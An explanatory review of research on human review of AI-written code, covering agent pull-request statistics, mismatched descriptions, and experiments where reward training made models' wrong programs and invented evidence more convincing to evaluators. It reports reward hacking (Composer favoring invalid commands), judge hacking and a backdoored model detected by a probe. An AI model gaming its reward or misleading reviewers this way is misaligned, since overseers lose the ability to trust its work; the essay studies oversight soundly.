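How to read the records also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Earlier research found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

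Other measures are just as hard to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that projects merged 76.8 percent of agents' pull requests and 82.8 percent of people's. Either difference could reflect stricter reviewing or worse code.

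Pham and Ghaleb also followed some of the code afterwards and found that developers removed 7.3 percent of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, compared with 4.1 percent of those that people had introduced. Half of the removals came within three days for agents' code and within 34 days for people's. Some of this code may have been wrong when a reviewer approved it, but developers also remove correct code when plans change, and agents did more work on tests and documentation, which tend to change quickly.

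### When the description doesn't match the code

Reviewers seem to notice some faults in agents' pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that only 1.7 percent of pull requests had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code, and projects accepted a far smaller share of these than of the rest. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

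The researchers manually sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by what had gone wrong. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed changes that were not in the code. In another 22.0 percent, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8 percent, it contained generic or placeholder text.

A reviewer can reject many of these mismatched pull requests without understanding the code. If the description promises new tests but the pull request contains no test files, the reviewer can see that from the list of changed files. The mismatched pull requests also received fewer reviews (0.42 on average, compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, compared with 0.64). Nothing in these numbers suggests that reviewers examined them more closely, and some projects may have closed unfinished work after barely looking at it.

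The acceptance rates are weak evidence about wrong code with a good description, because the researchers did not check whether any of the code was correct. Projects merged about 18,300 pull requests with no clear mismatch between description and code, and any number of them could contain faults like the one in the /safedir function.

The 1.7 percent figure is a rough estimate from an automatic score. To test the score, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand. About 74 percent of those it flagged were clearly mismatched, and it found only 55 percent of the mismatched ones. If the same rates held throughout the collection, about 550 pull requests, or 2.4 percent, would be clearly mismatched. That estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores rather than to mirror the whole collection.

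Other research also suggests that agents' descriptions mostly fit their code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with code changes in 24,014 pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. It used two measures of shared words and two language models that score similarity of meaning, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on all four. The comparison included only merged pull requests, so it left out any that projects had rejected because of a bad description.

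Pham and Ghaleb found more mixed results in a sample that included rejected pull requests. A pull request may contain several commits, which are saved steps that each have a short message. Agents' commit messages matched the code better than people's did (a median similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.68), but their descriptions of the whole pull request matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86, compared with 0.88). Agents may be better at describing each step than at summarizing the whole change.

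None of these scores shows whether a description is true. "Refuses files outside /safedir" and "usually refuses files outside /safedir" would probably get nearly the same score against the faulty function, but only the second would alert a reviewer.

### Workload and lost intent

Reviewers who are suspicious of AI-written code at first may not have time to act on their suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads to see how practitioners explain what is happening to code review, and analyzed a sample of 3,100 of them. A language model gave passages short labels, which the researchers used to map causes and effects, largely by hand.

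In many of these accounts, agents produce more code but the number of reviewers stays the same. Reviewers then read less closely or spend more of their day on reviews, which tires them. One practitioner wrote that engineers facing hundreds of AI-written pull requests are "skimming, not reading". The neat appearance of AI-written code can make this worse, because a hurried reviewer may take it as a sign of quality.

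Skepticism can make reviewers more careful. One practitioner described treating AI output like the work of an overconfident junior developer and reading every line as a puzzle. But reading this way is slow, and a team with a long queue may be unable to keep it up. A reviewer could therefore sincerely report being more careful with AI-written code while giving each change less attention than before.

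Practitioners also complain that nobody can explain why the code is written as it is. Suppose a reviewer notices that the /safedir function follows symbolic links, so a link inside the directory can open a file elsewhere. That could be a security hole, or someone may have added the link deliberately to share a folder. A human author could probably say which. If an agent wrote the function, the person who prompted it may never have considered links, and the reviewer has to work out the intended behavior from the rest of the project. In the survey, 29.7 percent of the people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve mentioned unclear intent.

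Agarwal and colleagues suggest that skimming changes can make later reviews worse. People learn a codebase partly by reviewing changes to it, so a team that skims them will understand less of the code when it reviews later changes.

These accounts suggest hypotheses but don't measure how reviewers behave. People with strong opinions write more blog posts, some posts come from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues present their map as a theory for others to test. Singh and colleagues' result on complexity gives it some indirect support, since complex code, like a long queue, limits how much a reviewer can check. But their experiment varied the code, not the workload.

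Many practitioners ration human attention, and some teams require a person's approval only for risky changes and let automated checks handle routine ones. Once agents write most changes, an AI label is little help in choosing which ones need a person, because nearly every change carries it. Complexity may be a better guide, and Singh and colleagues recommend that review tools point it out. But complexity isn't enough on its own, since the /safedir function is only four lines long.

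## Does training a model on human approval make its wrong code harder to catch?

Training a model on human approval probably makes its wrong code harder to catch when approval is easy to get. In the main experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a small model for passing two simple tests per problem, similar to those people write when checking a program. Ten students then judged its programs and accepted 48 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 30 percent before the training. A later critique found serious faults in how the researchers trained their models, though the worst affected a different task. Experiments on newer models have given mixed results, and they tested automatic checks instead of human reviewers.

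### How a reward for approval can favor wrong programs

The argument depends on the differences between correctness, human judgment and the reward used as a proxy for that judgment. Developers want correct programs, but training optimizes only the proxy reward.

One of the problems in the experiment by Wen and colleagues concerns a line of people buying cinema tickets. A ticket costs 25 rubles, and each person has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The program has to decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change in order. Here is a wrong solution, made up for illustration:

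```python
def can_sell(bills):
    till = 0
    for bill in bills:
        if till < bill - 25:
            return "NO"
        till += 25
    return "YES"
```

The program tracks how much money is in the till but not which bills. If three people arrive with 25, 50 and 50 rubles, it returns "YES". The correct answer is "NO", because the clerk gives the only 25-ruble bill to the second person and then has no change for the third. The program is right for many other short queues, such as 25, 25, 50, where it returns "YES", and 25, 100, where it returns "NO".

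Suppose a program gets a proxy reward of 1 for passing those two tests and 0 otherwise. The faulty program then gets the same reward as a correct one, as with the /safedir function. Programs that crash or fail either test get 0, so they become rarer during training.

Whether the model's code improves depends on how often it already solves the problem. Let *c* be the share of its attempts that are correct and *w* the share that are wrong but pass the two tests. Suppose, as a simplification, that training removes the failing programs and keeps the passing ones in the same proportions to each other. The correct share then rises from *c* to *c* / (*c* + *w*). The table applies this to two imaginary problems.

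| | Correct | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem the model sometimes solves, before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Same problem, after training | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Problem the model never solves, before training | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Same problem, after training | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Even this weak reward helps on the problem that the model sometimes solves, reducing wrong programs from 70 percent of attempts to 25 percent. On the problem it never solves, the model ends up with a perfect score but no correct programs.

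In both cases, every wrong program left after training passes the two tests. A reviewer who relied on those tests would have a false acceptance rate of 100 percent after training, up from 14 percent on the problem the model sometimes solves and 10 percent on the other. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even when the code improves. On the problem the model sometimes solves, the share of passing programs that are wrong is a quarter both before and after training.

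Real reviewers don't run exactly the tests used in training, so the argument applies to them only if they also tend to miss the faults those tests miss. That is plausible, since people often overlook unusual inputs, but confirming it requires an experiment with human reviewers.

### Ten students and a reward based on two tests

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it to imitate sample solutions from APPS, a collection of difficult programming puzzles. The puzzles have an average of about 34 tests each, and the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

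The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, the usual source of a proxy reward, so they ran a pilot study to see how people evaluate code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate these evaluators, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, defined as the two that the most programs had passed before this training.

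The proxy reward, based on two easy tests, imitated human judgment fairly closely. It correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, while the evaluators' judgments correlated with one another at 0.63. The program's actual correctness correlated with their judgments at only 0.49, so the two easy tests predicted a person's verdict better than correctness did.

For the main experiment, the researchers hired 20 students with Python experience, had each practice on ten programs, and kept ten students after dropping those who cheated or were very careless. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They could not copy the code, which stopped them from pasting it into ChatGPT. They did not know whether a program came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same puzzle twice.

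The students judged programs that each version of the model had written for 250 puzzles. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the model's programs after training, although the share of correct programs had barely risen.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate using only puzzles that both versions got wrong. This matters because a model that learned to solve the easy puzzles would make its remaining mistakes on harder ones, where faults may be harder to see.

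The students' approvals rose by 14.3 points and their wrong judgments by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, so the students had not simply become more lenient towards all programs. Their sensitivity (*d′*) would then have fallen by about 0.5.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they were not putting in less effort.

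Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. The researchers' test, which uses the size of each student's change, gives p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold. One or two easily misled students probably don't explain the result, but ten people are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

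The students mostly accepted wrong programs without claiming certainty. The increase was mainly in programs they marked as correct with 75 percent confidence, even though the payment scheme encouraged them to claim more confidence. A correct judgment earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75 percent, while a mistake earned $1 and $2 respectively. Someone with even odds of being right would therefore have expected $5 from claiming certainty and $3 from claiming 75 percent. The students may have had doubts that they could not resolve in ten minutes.

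The code itself and the results of the tests they ran misled these students. They saw the puzzle and the program, but no chat reply or argument that the code was right. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can make wrong code harder to recognize, but not that it makes explanations of code more persuasive.

### How wrong programs got past the students

Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of a student's three to five tests. In one case, a program passed all four of a student's tests and the student declared full confidence that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the puzzle's full set of tests. The earlier version's program for that puzzle passed none of the full set, but it failed the student's first test, so it didn't mislead the student.

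The model had never seen the students' tests, but Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the reward favored programs that work on easy inputs, and the students mostly tried easy inputs.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job each) and more branches and loops. On one puzzle, a student found a missing condition in the earlier version's program just by reading it. The trained model's program was too tangled to check this way, so the student wrote three tests, and it passed all of them. But it passed only 32.6 percent of the full set of tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.1 percent.

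The students also had shortcuts for finding faults, such as looking for code that might read beyond the ends of a list. On the cinema problem, the earlier version's program looked at the two previous people in line without checking that there were two, and a student quickly noticed this. The trained model's program included this check and passed all five of the student's tests, even though it was wrong.

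Avoiding visible errors is an improvement in itself, but such errors also give reviewers a reason to suspect the rest of the code. Training removed some of them without removing the deeper faults. The researchers measured readability across many programs but illustrated the other patterns with selected cases, so it is unclear how much each pattern contributed to the wrong approvals.

An automatic detector did not help either. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and it almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own model, and it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the deliberately flawed model had an internal signal for when to write bad code, whereas Wen and colleagues' model may have had no internal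 difference between its right and wrong programs for a probe to find.

### A stricter reward

To see whether the weak reward was responsible, the researchers trained another version of the model, rewarding it only when its program passed all the tests for a puzzle. Students then judged its programs for 160 of the 250 puzzles.

This version wrote more correct programs. Students also mistook its wrong programs for correct ones much less often than those of the model trained on two tests, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make wrong code harder to catch, and a reward closer to true correctness can avoid most of the harm.

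The simplified picture of training helps explain the difference. With the stricter reward, the program that counts money instead of bills earns nothing if even one test includes a line such as 25, 50, 50. Training then makes that kind of program less common, along with the obvious failures. But this works only when someone can supply enough good tests, which is easier for a puzzle than for a new feature in a large project.

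### When the model argues for its answer

The other half of the experiment did involve persuasion. Wen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question. Training with a proxy reward based on judgments of similar arguments raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, and training with one based on general chat ratings raised it from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The models' invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing than before training. Other trained models also invent evidence, but the cause is less clear. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found far more fabricated citations after the later stages of training, but did not vary the reward and concluded that the reward was "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause.

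### Faults in the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* that faults in the original paper's setup had probably inflated its results. They had noticed odd behavior while trying to build on the original code. A version of their critique later appeared on the blog track of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper.

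Their most serious objections concern the question-answering task. The training code cut each passage so short that about 87 percent of them lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the passage. The model being trained therefore usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so training could reward little except sounding right.

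Chandna and colleagues reran the training with a reward based on general chat ratings. Using roughly the original setup, they again found that the proxy reward rose but accuracy didn't. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, the problem disappeared and accuracy rose to more than 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

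They also tried the newer model and the new prompts with the shortened passages. The model learned little, but the original pattern, in which reward rises as accuracy falls, did not return. This weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible, because changing the model and prompts was enough to remove the pattern. It also suggests that the original result depends on details of the setup, which makes it hard to generalize from.

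For programming, the critics found two limits in the training code. It cut each problem description to 384 tokens, which left about a third of the descriptions incomplete. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, perhaps 40 lines of Python. A longer program would be cut off, so it would probably fail its tests and receive no reward.

The length limit could itself reward dense code. Helper functions take up space, so a program without them is more likely to fit within the limit. This is a plausible alternative explanation for why the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions. It explains the extra branches less well, since branches take up space too. The critics suggest that the branches may come from the shortened descriptions, because a model given only part of a requirement may add code for cases the description leaves unclear.

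Shortened descriptions could also have made some puzzles impossible to solve properly. On those puzzles, as on the imaginary problem that the model never solves, the model could earn a reward only by writing a wrong program that passes. This would help explain why approval rose so much more than correctness.

The critics did not test these explanations. They ran a few checks on the programming data and the model's starting accuracy, but did not repeat the programming training or any of the studies with people. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, and they think the risk is plausible for future models. They object that these experiments show little about how often this happens in ordinary training.

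In a reply on the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues described their work as a "model organism" study, in which researchers deliberately create a flawed system to learn how the flaw behaves. They said they had intended the rewards to be flawed, as human supervision is, but had not rewarded the models for deceiving people. They added that common training software shortens text in this way and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

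The reply is reasonable about the reward for programming, because people who evaluate code have limited time and write few tests. It is less convincing about the shortened text, because the original paper presented its method as a standard way of training and did not mention that so many passages and problems were incomplete. The reply also doesn't address whether the limit on program length made the code harder to read.

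### What remains of the result for code

Ten students accepted more wrong programs from the trained model, and the critique doesn't undermine that finding. The dispute is about what caused the result and whether it would happen elsewhere.

The weak reward is probably the main cause. It favored programs that pass simple tests, and those programs passed the students' simple tests. The version trained on all the tests also supports this, because its wrong programs fooled people much less often. Wen and colleagues do not mention using different length limits for that version, and if the limits were the same, they cannot explain the difference. Even the critics, in the forum version, thought it would be somewhat surprising if the limits accounted for most of the programming effect.

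A bigger reason for caution is that the programming experiment trained the model on two tests chosen to imitate human approval, not on human approval itself. Human judgments depend on much that the tests leave out. A reviewer may reject code because it is tangled, so training on real ratings might make programs more readable, not less. But real ratings could also reward polished comments or a confident chat reply, which would give the model more ways to win approval for wrong code.

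The setting also differs from code review. APPS puzzles are self-contained and have precise requirements, so the students could calculate the right answer for any input they thought of. Reviewers of a pull request often have to work out what the code should do, so they have fewer chances to notice a wrong result. But they may also have more than ten minutes, existing tests and colleagues to ask. The 18-point increase in false acceptance is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a company.

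### Tests on newer models

A more recent experiment suggests that a weak reward does not always make things worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to write short Python programs. One used a standard problem collection's ordinary tests, which sometimes accept wrong code, and the other used a stricter version of those tests. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

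Training on ordinary tests and training on stricter tests both improved the model. At the end, the model trained on stricter tests passed only 0.2 percentage points more unseen problems, and the researchers could rule out a gap as large as 1.5 points. The amount of wrong code rewarded under the ordinary tests stayed flat throughout training, whereas in the simplified picture it would have grown as obvious failures disappeared.

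The results may differ because Wen and colleagues used a weaker reward. They deliberately chose the two easiest tests for each difficult puzzle, whereas the newer experiment used the collection's full set of ordinary tests on easier problems. In the newer experiment, wrong programs that passed may have been too rare, or too varied, for training to reinforce them. But a steady rate of wrong rewards can still do harm. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), stricter tests rejected about 19 percent of the passing changes on the tasks they covered, and that share did not fall during training.

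Training on a judge's opinion seems riskier. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models that were trained in mathematics on the approval of an AI judge that had no answer key. The judge approved more and more of their solutions, but the solutions did not become more accurate. A larger model from the same family as the judge still accepted 77 percent of the errors that had fooled the original judge.

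*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found something similar. The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were fluent and confident, but they set up the problem wrongly or contained an arithmetic error. This result is more relevant to the worry about persuasive explanations than the programming experiment is, because the judge evaluated written reasoning. It still isn't evidence about people, who may notice different errors.

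These experiments suggest that the danger depends on how the reward checks the work. A judge who only reads a solution can keep rewarding it for looking correct, even when it is wrong. Tests limit this because a program has to produce the right output to pass. Two easy tests are a weak check, which may be why the model trained on them behaved more like the models trained on a judge's opinion. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

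Some companies now train coding models on the behavior of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its Composer model. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In one comparison, edits from the model trained this way were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's project, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

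The training also had problems largely unrelated to persuading anyone. Composer gives commands to other software, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Training then favored invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not receive a bad score. At another point, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

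Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of failure easier to detect, because people trying to get work done will complain when the model doesn't help. That is convincing for failures users notice, but a user who doesn't know about a fault has no reason to complain or remove the code. If Composer wrote the faulty /safedir function and nobody tried a path with two dots, the function would stay in the project and count as a success. Cursor's figures do not include how often users kept wrong code, so they cannot show whether faults in Composer's code became harder to catch.

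## Does running tests protect a reviewer better than reading the explanation?

Running tests can protect a reviewer better than reading an explanation, but only if the reviewer tries an input that exposes the fault and knows what the result should be. The most direct evidence is a small experiment in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), which asked 15 programmers to pick the correct program from several candidates. They succeeded 40 percent of the time without help and 84 percent when they first judged two tests. No experiment seems to have randomly given reviewers either tests or explanations for the same code, so the comparison is indirect. Reviewers can also read the code itself, and in one older experiment professionals found more faults that way than by testing.

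### What a failed test proves

A test can prove a program wrong, however convincing the program's explanation is. A reviewer who sees the /safedir function open the password file knows the function is faulty without reading any Python. The test's expected result has to be right, though, because a correct program will fail a test that expects the wrong result.

A passed test proves only that the program is right for the input it used. An explanation seems to cover every input, but a reviewer can't run it to check whether it is true. According to *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), no earlier method could automatically detect incorrect AI explanations of code repairs. The paper proposes one that uses metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes to match.

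### How many tests does it take?

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of its possible inputs, and a reviewer picks *k* inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* tests miss it with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one test exposes the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a program fails on a fifth of its inputs, three tests expose the fault about 49 percent of the time, and 34 tests expose it more than 99.9 percent of the time. These test counts are close to those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where pilot evaluators wrote two or three tests per program and each puzzle came with about 34 tests.

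But people don't choose inputs at random. They tend to pick short, ordinary ones, partly because the right results are easy to work out. So *p* should be the share of failing inputs among those a person would choose. Suppose the program still fails on a fifth of all inputs, but these are all unusual, and the reviewer picks one of them only one time in 50. The effective *p* drops from 20 percent to 2 percent, and 34 tests do about as well as three did before.

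| Chance that one test exposes the fault | With 3 tests | With 34 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.8% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 2% | 5.9% | 49.7% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The faulty cinema program tracks the total money in the till but not which bills are there. It handles all 12 possible lines of one or two people correctly, so testing only those lines has no chance of exposing the fault. It is wrong about one of the 27 possible lines of three people (25, 50, 50) and 19 of the 243 possible lines of five. Three random lines of five people would therefore expose the fault about 22 percent of the time, and 34 would expose it about 94 percent of the time.

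The formula also assumes the tests are independent. But a person who has tried one ordinary file in /safedir is likely to try another, and the second test adds almost nothing.

Passing a few easy tests can therefore be as uninformative as a matching explanation. Suppose again that 20 percent of changes are wrong, and that correct changes always pass. The same Bayesian calculation shows that passing three tests lowers the chance of error to about 11 percent if each test has a 20 percent chance of exposing the fault. If each test has only a 2 percent chance, the chance of error is still 19 percent, slightly higher than the 18.7 percent for an explanation that matched the requirement.

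### Judging tests before choosing a program

Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, a tool that chooses revealing inputs for the programmer. A model writes several programs and several tests for the same request, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the programmer the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing, since accepting or rejecting that test will rule out many of them.

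For example, one request was for a function that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the programmer to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the programmer says no, the tool discards every program that accepts that string.

The participants, a mix of Microsoft employees and doctoral students, each did three short Python tasks. Each task had four wrong programs from GPT-3.5 and a correct one from a published problem collection. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say which program, if any, was correct, and they could always copy and run the programs.

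Each participant did one task in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw all five programs at once. In the second, they began by saying whether each of two AI-written tests should pass. In the third, they saw only the inputs of those tests and had to supply the expected results. Correct answers about the tests removed one or two wrong programs from the list.

| | No tests supplied | Judged two tests | Supplied expected results |
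|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental workload (out of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (out of 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The gain from judging tests was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), but the gain from supplying expected results was not. Both kinds of help significantly reduced the workload participants reported. Differences in time and confidence were not significant.

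Part of the gain may come from the shorter list. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time among five programs and 25 to 33 percent among the three or four that remained, so lucky guesses explain little of the improvement. But the tool may have removed the most tempting wrong programs, which would raise accuracy without making anyone a better judge of the rest. A reviewer with a single pull request would not get this benefit, because there is no list to shorten.

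The mistakes people made without the tests suggest that good test inputs mattered too. On the underscore task, three people without the tests chose wrong programs. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote their own tests but could not find one that exposed the fault. On another task, two people tested only the programs that already looked promising.

The tests also helped people understand the requirement. One task used the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence", which puzzled several participants. Those with tests could point to an example when they asked about it, but the others had to invent one first. A good explanation might have helped in the same way, but the experiment did not include one.

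Supplying an expected result was harder than recognizing one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right result is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed result approved it. But half of those who had to supply a result answered 3, the first gap inside the list, so the tool discarded the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

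To try the method on more problems, the researchers replaced the programmer with a known correct program that answered every question perfectly. On one set of 427 short Python problems, a GPT-4 model's top-ranked program was correct for 67 percent of problems before any questions were answered and 82 percent after one answer. Real programmers would gain less, because they sometimes make mistakes like the one with the list.

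### Seeing values while the code runs

A reviewer may also miss a fault because checking takes too much work. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that makes it easier to see what a program does. It runs the code continuously and shows the values of variables beside each line, a technique called live programming. Of the 17 participants, most of whom were students, eight used this editor. The other nine used the same editor without the live values, but they could click a button to run the code and could print any value.

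Everyone did two tasks, each with five AI-written programs to choose from and edit. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five programs was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five programs were correct.

All six failures occurred in the group without live values. On the letter task, three people submitted a wrong program that they believed was right, which is over-reliance. On the dog task, three people ran out of time before they finished checking the programs. The researchers call this under-reliance, although these participants had not rejected a correct program. With so few people, three failures against none could easily be chance (*p* = 0.206 for each task).

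On the letter task, an explanation misled one participant who could have tested it. An opening comment said that the program resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not. The participant later named the comments as a key reason for choosing the program. They had run it on the supplied text but did not notice that two pairs were equally common. Five of the eight people with live values discovered the tie by looking at the program's intermediate values.

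The live values also saved effort on the dog task. People who had them spent a median of 14 percent of their time looking at the list of suggested programs, compared with 30 percent for the others (*p* = 0.02), and reported less mental effort and frustration. On the letter task, neither reading time nor workload differed significantly. Participants said they cared more about the code itself on the letter task because they expected the program to work on any text, whereas for the dog data they only needed the right answer for one table.

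Every participant in both this experiment and the TiCoder one could run code, so the experiments measure the effect of making execution easier or supplying useful inputs. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of being able to run code at all.

### Running code is not the same as testing it

Many people check AI-written code only by seeing whether it runs. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified scientists' descriptions of how they check such code. In 52.8 percent of the descriptions, scientists said they ran the code to check for errors. In 19.4 percent they said they read the code, and in 7.5 percent they said they compared its output with a known result. Only 2.8 percent mentioned a set of tests, the same share that mentioned asking the AI to explain the code.

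A program can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing, as when the /safedir function opens the password file or a program resolves ties in the wrong order. To catch these faults, the person running the code has to compare the result with the requirement.

Testing is also impractical for some code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that people often can't run part of a program on its own. Its account of earlier research suggests that they then have to read the code and simulate it mentally, but tend to skim it when an AI wrote it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests are hard to scale in real projects and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. For a web page, it recommends showing people the page itself. For a program that processes data, it suggests a summary of key decisions, such as how the program treats missing values.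 Such a summary is an explanation, so a user would still need a way to check that it was accurate.

Even a test aimed at the right part of a program can miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising coding agents whose code contained silent defects. The researchers divided successful supervision into steps: trying something relevant to the task, obtaining evidence that revealed the defect, interpreting that evidence correctly and getting the defect fixed.

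Participants obtained evidence that revealed the defect in 41.7 percent of cases in the study's first round and 57.1 percent in the second. Some who obtained it still failed at a later step. In one case, even a relevant test involving cancelled charges would not have exposed the defect, but reading the code could have.

### Reading the code itself

Explanations can be wrong about the code, but a reviewer who reads the code sees the instructions the computer will follow. Researchers compared code reading with testing long before AI wrote code. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) studied 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, who averaged ten years' experience. The work appeared in a journal in 1987, and other researchers have since repeated the experiment several times.

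Each participant looked for faults in three programs, using a different method on each:

- Code reading: working out what each small piece of code does, combining these descriptions into an account of the whole program, and comparing that account with the requirement.
- Functional testing: choosing inputs from the requirement without seeing the code, including values at the limits of what the program should accept.
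- Structural testing: reading the code to choose inputs that make every statement run at least once, then comparing the results with the requirement.

The professionals did best by reading. They found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than the average for the two testing methods (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), even though most of their experience was with functional testing. They also found 1.49 more faults per hour by reading. One group of students did about equally well with reading and functional testing, and worse with structural testing. In the other group, the three methods did not differ significantly.

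Testers noticed only 70.3 percent of the faults that were visible in the output of their own tests. The tests ran 97 percent of the programs' statements on average, but the percentage of statements run did not correlate significantly with the number of faults found.

Reading also gave the professionals a better sense of how many faults they had missed. After each session, they estimated the percentage of faults they had found. The estimates correlated strongly with the true percentage after reading the code (0.79), but not at all after functional testing. One possible reason is that readers know which parts of the code were hard to follow, while testers can't tell from passed tests how many faults remain.

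Later experiments with students were less favorable to reading. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), Roper, Wood and Miller had 47 students use similar methods on small C programs. The methods were about equally effective overall, but the best one depended on the program and its faults. Combining methods worked much better than using any one alone.

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times at four universities. Code reading did worse than testing in all six repetitions that included it. Average effectiveness was 79 percent for tests chosen from the requirement, 78 percent for tests chosen from the code and 47 percent for reading.

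That comparison favors testing because the researchers scored testing and reading differently. A tester succeeded by creating a test that would reveal the fault, even without noticing it, while a reader had to report the fault. If testers noticed about 70 percent of the faults their tests revealed, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, the two testing figures would fall to about 55 percent. This estimate is rough because the 70 percent comes from different people and programs, but it suggests that much of the 32-point gap comes from the scoring.

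The remaining difference may be due to experience, since students find it harder to work out what unfamiliar code does. The results also depended on the program. Juristo and colleagues found that reading was only slightly worse than testing for one of the three programs in their experiments, and they could not explain why.

None of these readers had an explanation. Basili and Selby used programs without comments, which they called a worst case for readers. Their readers had to write their own account of the code and then compare it with the requirement. In the think-aloud study by Kaufman and Murali, people mostly worked in the opposite order, from the text to the code. Writing an independent account could make readers less likely to see only what they expect, though no experiment here tested that directly.

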